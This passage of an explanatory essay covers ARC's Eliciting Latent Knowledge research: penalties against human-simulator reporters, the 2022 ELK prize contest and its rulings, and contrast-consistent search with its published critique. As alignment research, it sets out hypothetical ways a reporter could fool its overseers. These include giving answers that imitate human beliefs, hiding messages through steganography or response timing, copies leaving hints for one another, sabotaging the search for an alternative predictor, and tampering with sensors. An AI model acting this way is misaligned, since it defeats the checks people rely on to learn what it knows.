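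The reader also offered a counterexample that doesn't involve beliefs. In it, the predictor has one variable per moment for whether a theft shows at that moment, and another for whether there was ever a theft. If the last moment's variable always gives the right answer in training, a reporter can save time by reading only that variable. ARC accepted this as a different kind of counterexample, which also works against the ordinary time penalty, and said it hadn't worked through the details of any defense.

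The downstream penalty may still produce a bad reporter that contains the translator, as the builder hoped the time penalty would. The bad reporter in the robber story contains it, since that reporter takes its shortcut only on some questions. A builder who knew the shortcuts could search for a translator that scores well in combination with them, then remove them. Usually nobody will know the shortcuts in advance, so Christiano and colleagues suggest having people with AI assistants play the same game and keep whatever information helps them, including the translator. Their plan depends on improving the penalties until bad reporters typically contain a translator, which they think is less than 50 percent likely to happen.

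### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. If training had produced a predictor with these variables in other places, the translator would give gibberish. The human simulator reads only the variables that represent the video and the actions, so it would go on working after almost any other change. The builder can therefore add a penalty of

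log(number of predictors the reporter works well with)

Christiano and colleagues say that this expression leaves two important things unspecified: what "works well with" means and how to estimate the number of predictors. Nobody could count the predictors by trying each one, since a network with only 1,000 yes-or-no settings has 2^1000 versions.

The logarithm comes from an argument about compression, which a reply in the comments on ARC's announcement explains with an example. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify the predictor, and only eight predictors give consistent answers when paired with a certain reporter. Someone who has the reporter then needs only log₂ 8 = 3 bits to specify which of the eight is the predictor, so the reporter saves 997 bits. An honest reporter should save more than a human simulator because it depends on more of the predictor's reasoning. Its parameters both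 answer questions and help to describe the predictor.

### From a count to a search

The pseudocode fills the first gap with a test of whether the reporter works well with a candidate predictor. The candidate takes a real situation and a set of actions and produces a video of what it predicts will happen. A person watches the video and asks a question, the reporter answers it from the candidate's z, and the person grades the answer. The reporter works well with that candidate if its average grade is good.

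To fill the second hole, Christiano and colleagues replace the count with a search. Instead of asking how many predictors would work with the reporter, they ask how simple a predictor could be and still work with it. Each candidate θ gets a score

L(θ) = average loss on the person's questions + ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the squared L2 norm from the complexity penalty, applied to the candidate. Gradient descent starts from the real predictor and looks for the lowest score. The result is the alternative predictor, and the reporter's penalty is

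L(predictor) − L(alternative) + ‖reporter‖²

The difference between the first two terms measures how much more complex the real predictor is than the simplest predictor that would be enough for the reporter. The last term penalizes the reporter's own complexity.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. It covers the two usual reporters and a human simulator that has memorized the predictor, which is the breaker's counterexample to this penalty.

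| Predictor | Reporter | L(predictor) | L(alternative) | ‖reporter‖² | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Direct translator | 100 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Complex | Human simulator | 100 | 5 | 40 | 135 |
| Complex | Simulator with memorized predictor | 100 | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Simple | Direct translator | 10 | 9 | 60 | 61 |
| Simple | Human simulator | 10 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Simple | Simulator with memorized predictor | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

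The memorizing reporter randomly spot-checks the predictor before each answer. If the predictor matches its memory, the reporter answers as a human simulator would, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. It works with only one predictor, so it gets the best possible result on the original count, log 1 = 0, for very little extra computation. The builder's only defense is that memorizing takes parameters, but this fails if the predictor is huge and has a short description, a combination that ARC's list of hard features allows.

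With these numbers, the ordinary simulator also gets a lower penalty than the translator when the predictor is simple, because there is little in the predictor to compress. Memorizing doesn't lower the simulator's penalty further, since any reduction in the difference is offset by the extra parameters. But if the builder multiplies the difference by ten, the penalties for the complex predictor are 160 for the translator, 990 for the ordinary simulator and 140 for the memorizing one, so the memorizing simulator has the lowest penalty even when the predictor is complex. Christiano and colleagues say elsewhere in the ELK report that the two parts must have equal weight.

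They still consider this penalty promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is typical. For simple predictors, they suggest compressing the reporter as well, by training only part of it and filling in the rest with a search for consistent answers. For instance, the trained part might specify only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, and the search would find the pattern of particles that fits. But the trained part has to rule out the human simulator, or the search will find that instead. Nobody knows whether any simple description can rule it out.

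### Two flaws that the count didn't have

The candidates in the search never have to predict real videos, so, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the simplest consistent candidate would be one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens. Almost any reporter can answer questions about a room where nothing happens, so L(alternative) would be small for both the translator and the simulator. Only ‖reporter‖² would separate them, leaving the builder with the complexity penalty that the breaker has already defeated.

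Their remedy is to check conditional probabilities as well as single answers. For example, people know that a block usually stays where it is, so they have a view about how likely it is to be at a spot if it was there a moment ago. A predictor that gives almost every event too low a probability would fail such checks. But the code contains no such check, and Christiano and colleagues say it is very unclear how to set one up in general. It would have to allow for human mistakes without becoming trivial, someone would have to choose which situations to average over, and it might not be about probabilities at all. They postpone the question because they wouldn't know how to turn even a perfect check into a working algorithm.

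A footnote describes the second flaw. Running a complete search for an alternative predictor at every training step would be very slow, so Christiano and colleagues would keep one alternative and improve it alongside the real predictor. They add that if each search starts afresh, the reporter can also learn to make the search too difficult. Gradient descent then gets stuck near its starting point, and the difference between L(predictor) and L(alternative) almost disappears. In the table's first world, an ordinary simulator that made the search this difficult without extra parameters would reduce its penalty from 135 to about 40, well below the translator's 70.

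The original count doesn't have this flaw, because the number of predictors that work with a reporter doesn't depend on whether anyone can find them. The flaw appears only when the builder replaces the count with something a computer could estimate. According to the same footnote, a real algorithm would need to look at how much the reporter compresses each step of gradient descent. The ELK report contains no code for this, and `minimize`, the function that performs the search, consists of two comments.

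### Penalizing inconsistency across inputs

So far a person has judged each answer separately. The builder could instead run the predictor on many inputs and have people look for patterns in the reporter's answers. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case may be a human simulator.

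Christiano and colleagues hope this will make cheating computationally demanding. A reporter that doesn't know which other inputs people will compare has to prepare answers that stay consistent across an enormous number of possible combinations. They cite a result from the theory of computation about a weak checker who questions powerful but untrustworthy provers. The checker can verify many more claims when it questions two provers who can't communicate, because their answers must agree whatever it asks each of them, whereas a single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say.

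The comparison depends on keeping the copies of the reporter apart. A reader of ARC's announcement suggested that a clever enough AI might leave hints in the environment for its other copies. ARC called this an important family of counterexamples that the ELK report didn't really address. One idea in its reply was to train the reporter on the probability it assigns to answers consistent with the other copies' answers, instead of on its score in the game. ARC set the problem aside until it understood the rest of ELK better.

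The penalty itself has three steps in the pseudocode:

1. Choose a quantity X that people can describe in words, and list its possible values.
2. Draw many accounts z from the predictor, ask the reporter each time which value describes X best, and count the answers.
3. Show a person the resulting percentages, and use their judgment of how implausible these are as the penalty.

The second step is nearly complete apart from small errors, such as giving the predictor the outcome instead of the actions. The other two steps are stubs. The code calls `sample_consistency_check` to choose X but never defines it, and the only guidance is a comment that the details will probably depend on the kind of check. `implausibility`, which represents the person's judgment, has a description of its inputs and output but no implementation. These two functions determine which reporter gets the smaller penalty,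 so neither player can say much until someone gives an example of a check.

### The correlation that gives the simulator away

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that everything looks normal. Overall, the diamond looks safe about 2 percent of the time. Some plans also have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, which can corrupt nearby locations. The predictor has learned that X raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent. People can notice X, but they still put the chance of tampering at 1 percent.

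For plans with X, the predictor gives the diamond a 50% chance of looking safe. When the diamond does look safe, the human simulator attributes this either to the vault stopping the robber or to someone tampering with the camera. A person considers these equally likely, so the simulator reports each with probability of about 50% × 50% = 25%. It almost never reports both, because one explanation is enough. The direct translator instead reports the predictor's own beliefs.

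| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both, if independent | Both, according to the ELK report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6% | 0.5% |

The last figure for the human simulator should be about half as large. A person thinks both events happen in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases, which is about 0.5% of the cases where the diamond looks safe. The predictor expects the diamond to look safe only half the time, so the simulator should report both events in about 0.25% of cases. This makes the contrast with 6% slightly stronger.

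A person can therefore penalize the reporter for making tampering and safety exclude each other too strongly. The check requires the frequencies of all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no facts: whether the plan has X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. These frequencies show whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of a safe-looking diamond. If people overestimate it, the simulator's two explanations occur together too often instead of too rarely, so the penalty has to switch direction.

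In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues claimed that whenever people underestimate this chance, the simulator always shows a larger negative correlation than the translator, whatever the translator's answers. A reader of ARC's announcement challenged this. The simulator's answers depend only on human beliefs and on how often the diamond looks safe, not on whether tampering and a successful defense can happen together according to the predictor. If X gives each a 25 percent chance but they never occur together, the simulator still reports both 0.25 percent of the time, while the translator never reports both and gets the larger penalty.

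ARC agreed that such cases exist, for example if something in the environment is deliberately producing them. But it expected them to be rare, because correlations between real events should be higher than people expect about as often as they are lower. The reader accepted this, but the "always" in the footnote is still wrong, and in a game about worst cases the breaker could choose a world full of exceptions.

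### How a reporter could cheat

The breaker needs a bad reporter that passes these checks. Christiano and colleagues sketch one that begins with the human simulator's beliefs and then corrects them:

1. Find a property X of the current plan and two facts Y and Z that a human simulator would correlate suspiciously, given X.
2. Work out whether the suspicious correlation is positive or negative.
3. Change the beliefs about Y and Z to push the correlation the other way, without changing what the camera shows.
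4. Repeat until the penalty is low enough.

In the example, the cheater would sometimes report that there was tampering and that the diamond is safe anyway. It could look more consistent than the direct translator by pushing the correlation past zero. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this rules out the whole approach. They call the strategy a rough sketch and say a careful refutation would require writing out the checks and the cheating algorithm, then verifying that the cheater gets a low loss.

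The cheater must also be faster than the translator. Most of its work depends only on the human's Bayes net, but in step 2 it has to find where people's probabilities are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor several times. The breaker avoids this with an intermediate model. If the human's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10^12 × N, the cheater can compare the human's probabilities with those of a model of size 2N. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, running the intermediate model 1,000 times takes 2,000N units of compute. A translator that reads 1 percent of the predictor's net takes 10^10 × N, five million times as much.

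### Would a slightly better model be enough?

A reader of ARC's announcement doubted that such a small model could protect the cheater. The reader compared the direct translator with a cheater that uses the intermediate model, on plans with two kinds of property. The intermediate model can handle the first kind, so both reporters pass the checks and the cheater wins because it is faster. The second kind involves tricks too strange for the intermediate model, so the cheater can't identify what to correct and fails the checks. The translator should therefore win if the builder puts enough weight on consistency.

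ARC answered that the cheater would do only slightly worse on the checks and could make up for it by being faster and simpler. When the reader asked why, ARC said that a model of size 2N seemed likely to find only a small fraction of the differences between a model of size N and one of size 10^12 × N.

ARC's reason was that the huge model isn't much better at prediction than the model of size 2N. Even a rough idea of how far off human probabilities are is enough to correct most of a correlation. The correlations that look most suspicious come from the largest human errors, which a slightly better model will probably find too.

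This reply makes the counterexample plausible but leaves out how often the cheater fails, which determines the result. Suppose each failed check adds 1 to the loss and the translator's slowness adds 0.05. The cheater beats the translator if it fails 1 check in 100, for a loss of 0.01, but not if it fails 1 in 10, for a loss of 0.1. The builder can affect the failure rate by choosing harder checks, and a comment in the pseudocode recommends adversarial ones. But the builder hasn't defined the function that chooses the checks, so the breaker can't calculate the rate.

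The reader also tried to improve the cheater by having it use the intermediate model only in situations that the model fully understands and translate in all others. This version would need a way to recognize, with little computation, which situations the model understands. It would also have to translate whenever any of the many inputs it examined contained something strange, which could happen on almost every question. And if it was confident that the intermediate model understood a situation, it might as well report what that model knew, and the reader thought a reporter that did this would be acceptable.

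The reader asked whether the breaker would still have a counterexample if the translator always got the lowest expected penalty for inconsistency. ARC suspected so but wasn't sure, and said that extending the counterexample might require more concrete details about how the cheater would pass the checks. It was also interested in basically any concrete proposal for a check that seemed workable.

Christiano and colleagues had been similarly cautious in the ELK report. They suspect some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They also expect a reporter could find it quickly in some possible worlds. But they call the argument very far from watertight and think there may well be a check that gives direct translation a large speed advantage. If they had to train a reporter in practice, they would have highly skilled people invent the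 checks case by case.

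## What did the prize contest demand, and where did entries test the rules?

In January and February 2022, ARC offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 to play the builder by proposing a training strategy. An entry could win without solving ELK, but only if the breaker would need "something new about the test case" to defeat it. In practice, an entry had to handle ARC's nine hard features.

This was a lower bar than the worst-case standard, because an entry only had to work in the kinds of world that someone had already described. The bar could rise during the contest, because if several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample that later entries also had to handle. ARC also awarded a total of $11,000 to four existing proposals and added the counterexamples against those proposals to its list.

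Any entry that met the condition would earn at least $5,000. To earn $50,000, an entry had to present an idea that ARC hadn't considered and either look promising enough or require a new idea to break. ARC offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew and for proposals with novel counterexamples, because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute.

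Entrants could ignore two difficulties. First, they could assume that the original predictor simply does inference in a model of the world and hasn't learned to search for ways of achieving something. They had to deal with such a search only if their own training scheme would encourage it. Second, ARC said in the comments on the announcement that it would definitely pay $50,000 for a strategy whose only known weakness was that a clever reporter might leave hints for its other copies.

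### Three ways to be precise enough

ARC described a tradeoff between stating a strategy precisely and supplying a counterexample to it. An entrant had three options:

1. State the strategy clearly enough that ARC could see how to implement it without wondering what the entrant meant.
2. Describe a broad idea, and add a new counterexample showing why the whole category can't work.
3. Describe a broad idea, and add one very specific version of it that ARC could understand precisely.

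An entry that did none of these left ARC to invent the version it would then try to break.

ARC advised that an entrant proposing a regularizer should probably have at least one concrete case in mind, with all nine hard features, and confirm that the regularizer favors the direct translator there. In an invented example, an entrant wants to penalize reporters for reading many of the predictor's variables. The predictor has 10^12 variables, and each human concept depends on 1 percent of them, so the direct translator must read 10^10 variables to find the diamond. The human simulator only has to read the video, which has 1,000 frames of a million pixels each, or 10^9 variables. The simulator therefore gets the smaller penalty, and the entrant can revise the idea before submitting it. Passing such a check wouldn't prove that a regularizer works in every case, but the contest didn't require that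 proof.

People could also email a rough outline. ARC said it might, for example, reply "this qualifies", ask them to be clearer, or say that it couldn't easily understand the proposal. ARC warned that the rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion.

### The "digital neuroscience" proposal

Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, entered the contest and encouraged others to do so in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). In his forum comments, collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he also describes two "stub" proposals he had sent to ARC. ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered them, and he posted them so that ARC could explain why.

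The first stub would add a term to the loss that rewards the AI for using human concepts. In Karnofsky's deliberately cartoonish version, an AI scores higher if people doing "digital neuroscience" find its network easier to probe and discover more interesting things in it. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons matched nothing familiar. Developers could then train the AI hard without its concepts drifting from human ones. Under the contest's rules, this was a broad idea with neither a counterexample nor an exact version.

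Christiano replied that a lot depends on what the term is. If it only rewards interesting findings, the network will develop neurons designed to look interesting. These neurons should be connected to the computation that makes the predictions, but he said there were no real candidates for defining that connection. He thought the proposal might work if the neuroscientists were good enough at their job, but then its success would come mostly from their progress in understanding networks.

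Christiano expected that the breaker could easily defeat any concrete definition of interpretability the builder could have given at the time, even one based on human judgments. If the builder instead relies on the neuroscientists to think of something clever, the breaker can suppose that they don't.

For a concrete version, suppose the builder counts how many familiar concepts have a neuron that switches on whenever people would say the concept applies. A predictor with a million neurons could get full marks on 100 concepts by adding 100 display neurons that feed into nothing else. It would grow by only 0.01 percent, and the rest of the network could stay as unlike human concepts as before. The builder might then count only neurons whose removal makes the predictions worse. But training could produce a network that detects whether its display neurons are present and predicts badly when they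 are removed.

Another reply was apparently Ajeya Cotra's, since Christiano says he agrees with "Ajeya and Mark". It raised the objection about competitiveness, that a predictor required to use human concepts could lose out to an unrestricted one. The reply allowed that the proposal might work in practice if the performance loss were small and developers coordinated, but said ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

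This led Karnofsky to ask why the same objection didn't defeat every penalty that pushes training away from a fast human simulator. Mark Xu, another co-author of the ELK report, answered by comparing the costs of training the reporter and the predictor. Karnofsky was asking how the game worked, not contesting a decision. Xu's answer gives entrants a usable rule that penalties should apply to the reporter and not to the predictor.

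The objection is fair under that rule, though it doesn't show that readable predictors predict worse. Christiano noted that to overcome it, a builder would have to argue that for any alien model, there is a comprehensible one with similar complexity and the same behavior. The breaker only needs it to be plausible that some alien model has no such counterpart.

Karnofsky's second stub asked the AI to build a "mini-model", small enough to be clearly less intelligent than its human supervisors, that would do the same predicting and reporting. The AI could revise the mini-model in each round, and its loss would depend on how well the previous round's version performed. Karnofsky hoped that a small model would be bad at imitating a larger one's reasoning, so that a human simulator would build a poor mini-model, while a direct translator would only have to compress what it already had. He said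 the likely failure was that a small model might imitate people well enough. The reply about competitiveness left this stub for later.

### What the judges paid for

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them, about one in six. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. Another 24 proposals received honorable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total awarded to $274,000.

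The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals that 25 people submitted before January 14. The prizes totaled $70,000, and the largest, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on the board.

Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and it had underestimated how much they would converge. Its list of successful strategies credits these numbers of people or teams:

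| Strategy | People or teams credited |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | 16 |
| Penalize the reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor | 6 |
| Train a sequence of reporters | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state | 2 |
| Require the reporter to be continuous | 1 |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions | 1 |

### What counted as new?

ARC gave only honorable mentions to entries that rewarded varied answers, saying it had already listed the counterexample to them, a human simulator that randomizes its answers.

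Other entries that earned honorable mentions tried to recognize a human simulator by comparing the reporter with a model known to predict human behavior. One version trains a second model to predict people from the reporter's activations (the numbers inside its network). Another measures how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well. The breaker replies with an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers but is so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to another task. Cryptographers widely consider a very strong form of this scrambling possible, and ARC thought simpler forms would defeat these proposals. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, the scrambled version can be too.

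One entrant who won nothing described a similar idea in the comments on ARC's announcement. The proposal would train a new head on the network to be a human simulator, and penalize the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation or reading similar parts of the predictor. The entrant also gave a counterexample in which the reporter wastes computation and reads random parts of the predictor to look different. The entrant didn't know why the proposal had failed, and guessed that the counterexample was too obvious or too close to an old one, or that someone else had already had the idea.

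The most popular strategy rewarded reporters whose answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. An honest description of the world seems to carry information in an especially simple form, while answers based on random numbers might be very hard to decode. The breaker first replied that a reporter could use steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. Choosing among 16 wordings of an answer can convey log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while an honest "yes" or "no" conveys at most one.

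A reporter can also send information by answering arbitrarily whenever people are unsure. If the true answer to such questions is "yes" 90 percent of the time, each honest answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, but an arbitrary one can carry a full bit. ARC considered these channels essentially always available, so the breaker wasn't making a substantive new assumption. Proposals that failed this way earned honorable mentions. A critic of the contest, throwaway8238, pointed out that even a reporter limited to one yes-or-no answer could send information by varying how long it takes to reply.

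Stronger entries discarded the wording of the reporter's answers or asked questions with few possible answers. They also required answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. The reporter then has to hide its message by choosing which possible world to describe, among those that fit what people have seen. It could use facts unconnected to anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can avoid irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering seems possible, many relevant facts are uncertain too, including whether any tampering occurred. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always encode messages this way efficiently. The breaker has to assume that it sometimes can, and ARC considered that assumption substantive, so these entries won prizes.

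### An ambiguous ruling

Several entries limited how many of the predictor's activations the reporter could use. If the reporter chooses which ones to read for each question, the breaker can adapt the counterexample used against the downstream penalty. In the adapted version, predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true.

Another version penalizes the reporter if a separate model can reconstruct the video from the activations it read. The breaker replies that sometimes the activations with the lowest penalty show what people will believe but not what is true. ARC said that such counterexamples had the same structure as the old one but weren't technically the same. It called whether to award a prize "a little bit ambiguous", but mostly didn't have to decide, because most of the proposals had other ingredients that required a more complex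 counterexample.

The builder could instead give the reporter a fixed set of activations for each kind of question. The breaker then describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language. Where the predictor stores a fact depends on which other facts it has detected and in what order, so no small fixed set of activations is enough.

Another option was to train many reporters, each with a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections would allow translation but not human simulation. Suppose, for illustration, that the translator needs 1,000 particular activations and the simulator needs 10 others. If the builder keeps each activation with probability 0.999, all the translator's activations survive 37 percent of the time and all the simulator's survive 99 percent of the time. About one in 100 of the selections that allow translation would therefore exclude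 the simulator, which might be useful if there are many reporters. But the breaker can make the translator need a million activations. To keep the 37 percent chance, the builder can then drop only about one activation in a million, and only about one in 100,000 of the selections that allow translation would exclude the simulator.

ARC gave no general test for what counted as new, but the contest's terms suggest one that fits most of its decisions. The terms required a new feature of the test case, so a new bad reporter isn't enough. The obfuscated simulator doesn't count because it is only a more sophisticated reporter, whereas efficient hiding places for messages are a new fact about the world. In the ambiguous case, the judges had to decide whether predicting beliefs from fewer activations is a different fact from predicting them earlier.

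Two other prize-winning strategies fit this test. One compressed the predictor's state until the reporter could answer questions but couldn't work out what people would see. The breaker's compressor runs a human simulator and efficiently encodes the answers. It can discard everything that means nothing to people, so it compresses better than any method that would help with translation. But the simplest version has to list every possible world, and ARC wasn't sure the counterexample was computationally feasible. Assuming that an efficient shortcut exists was a further pessimistic step.

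The other strategy was to train a reporter for each of a series of gradually stronger predictors and penalize only the change from one reporter to the next. If adding a human simulator takes a million bits and updating an honest translator takes 10,000, the honest update has the smaller penalty at every step. But a predictor may switch to a completely different way of predicting, such as tracking cells instead of objects in the Game of Life. If a translator for the new method takes five million bits, adding a human simulator for that part has the smaller penalty, even if the predictor gives the method little weight at first. The reporter then translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates people for the rest.

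### When one undefined word decided the outcome

Marks's strategy required the reporter to be continuous, meaning that its answers should change little when the world changes little. ARC explains it with a series of thefts in which a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera. The screen takes 1 second to go up in the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about 0.002 seconds and goes up entirely between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, so the direct translator answers them alike. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth.

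To penalize this jump, the builder must define which worlds are "close". The simplest definition is that two worlds are close when the predictor's activations are close. The breaker then supposes that the predictor describes the world in sentences. "The diamond is in the room" and "the diamond is not in the room" differ by one word, so these worlds may count as close even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. If a fake screen makes the video look the same in both, the translator is penalized for changing its answer, while the simulator answers "yes" both times and is not penalized.

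The builder could ask the predictor to learn a smoother description, such as one that changes continuously over time. ARC replied that such a description may not exist. The world itself can also change abruptly. If a ball only just clears a ridge, for instance, a tiny change in its momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC hadn't seen or found any definition of continuity under which the translator is more continuous than the simulator.

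Marks still won a prize, while Karnofsky's first stub, which also depended on an undefined term, did not qualify. A likely reason is that "close" has an obvious first definition, which "digital neuroscience" lacks. ARC could try that definition and then find that the breaker needed a new kind of predictor to defeat it.

Abram Demski's strategy used the reporter to ask what would have happened if something had been different. It has five steps:

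1. A person questions the reporter about a situation.
2. The person, or a random draw, picks a change to one answer, such as "What if the diamond had been stolen?"
3. The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. It reruns everything downstream of that change.
5. The reporter answers other questions, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

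The third step would be fairly simple if each answer depended on a few fixed variables. ARC didn't think this would be true in general, for the same reason that a fixed set of activations fails, so the builder has to define "smallest". ARC tried defining it as changing the fewest activations, and described a bad reporter that exploits this definition.

This reporter checks one fixed part of the predictor, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as an ordinary human simulator. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a code for an imagined change and answers as a person would after watching the same video and accepting that change. A signal of just 20 yes-or-no activations could encode 2^20, or about a million, different changes. If a realistic theft would require changing 10,000 activations, the search will alter the signal instead,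 and the reporter's answers will all sound plausible.

A different definition of "smallest" might rule out this trick. ARC said it didn't think any of the available definitions worked, but it described a bad reporter for only one of them.

### Disagreements with the counterexamples and the judging

One retroactive prizewinner challenged ARC's counterexample to the strategy of predicting what imaginary sensors would show. In the comments on ARC's announcement, they specified the proposal more precisely. A separate AI would write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor, and the predictor would receive the construction work as part of the situation, so the sensor would no longer appear without a cause.

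The prizewinner also argued that the number of ways to sense something is limited, because sensors differ in only a few respects, such as wavelength, sensitivity and spacing. Another AI could search for the combination of sensors most likely to alarm people, then explain the readings in fewer than five pages. If the breaker claimed that no small set of futuristic sensors could detect the damage, the prizewinner wanted a specific example. The game's rules allow this request for detail. In the results, ARC referred to its earlier counterexamples and said it was generally interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering with the sensors.

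ARC admitted that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct. It also said that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent signal of an idea's value. throwaway8238 similarly concluded that entrants could infer very little from not getting a detailed reply, because there were so many submissions to handle.

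The same critic, throwaway8238, objected more fundamentally that the problem as stated can't be solved. The critic argued that most of the successful strategies need some assumption about how the AI works inside. Marks's strategy needs a structure on which continuity makes sense, and Demski's might work if both the predictor and the reporter had a known structure. The critic therefore wanted builders to say what kind of AI they are defending against, because otherwise "we can always handwave away any 'solution'".

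The ELK problem starts from a known architecture and loss function, and the builder may modify both, so throwaway8238's objection partly misdescribes the rules by treating the AI's loss function as a black box. A commenter on the contest announcement asked whether a strategy had to work for arbitrary architectures. The answer was approximately yes, but a strategy that worked only for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, would still be interesting.

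The objection is stronger when it concerns what the predictor learns, because the breaker gets to choose that. When an entry relied on a regularity in the predictor's activations, ARC described a predictor without it. The worst-case standard allows this, and an entrant could win a prize by forcing ARC to describe such a predictor.

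## What happens when a method is specified completely enough to run?

ARC sometimes had to decide what a contest entrant meant by a word like "close" before it could look for a counterexample. Code needs no such interpretation, and other people can run it to see what the method finds. A year after the ELK report, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), with a short formula and working code. Within about a year, a second group had challenged the method with a proof and experiments.

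### A loss that needs no labels

CCS avoids the difficulty that defeated the baseline strategy. It uses no human labels, so there is no labeler for a reporter to imitate. Burns and colleagues rely on logic instead, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
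2. Run a language model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the last word would be the most obvious difference between them.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into the probability that a statement is true.

The language model itself doesn't change. If the probe gives probability p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, the loss for that question is

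loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, one probe assigns "cats are mammals" a probability of 1 and the other assigns it 0, and both have the lowest possible loss. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues try both readings and report the more accurate one, so a probe can't score below 50 percent. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" end without labels, since joining a true statement to a false one makes a false statement.

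"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten sets of questions. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the questions. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, gave 67.2 percent. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent.

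Another test more closely resembles ELK. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to continue the pattern. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the probe still found information that the model's answers no longer reflected. However, people already knew the answers to all of these questions.

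### A breaker's reply in two lines

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is only one of many features that minimize this loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "m". Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

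p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − h = 0

min(p⁺, p⁻) = min(h, 1 − h) = 0

The second line holds because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The loss is a sum of squares, so it can't go below zero, and a probe that looks for the letter "m" does as well as one that reports the truth.

A real probe's outputs get close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for probes that are less than certain. They start with any probe and any property. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the property, they replace both of its probabilities with one minus their value. The altered probe matches the property on every question and has the same loss as the original.

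This theorem needs a small correction to the formula, which favors low probabilities for no good reason. The second and third rows of the table show such a flip, which lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02 under the original formula. Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetrical version of the loss in both the theorem and their experiments. Readers would not see the bias in a verbal description such as "make the answers consistent and confident".

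A builder could still defend CCS. The theorems show that bad probes exist, but they don't show that training would find one, or even that such a simple classifier could represent it. Without an experiment, the two sides would have to argue about which outcome was plausible. Rohin Shah, who had been unable to reproduce Christiano's judgments of plausibility, was one of Farquhar's co-authors. Because CCS was code, they could train the probes and see which outcome occurred.

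### Bananas, sheds and Alice

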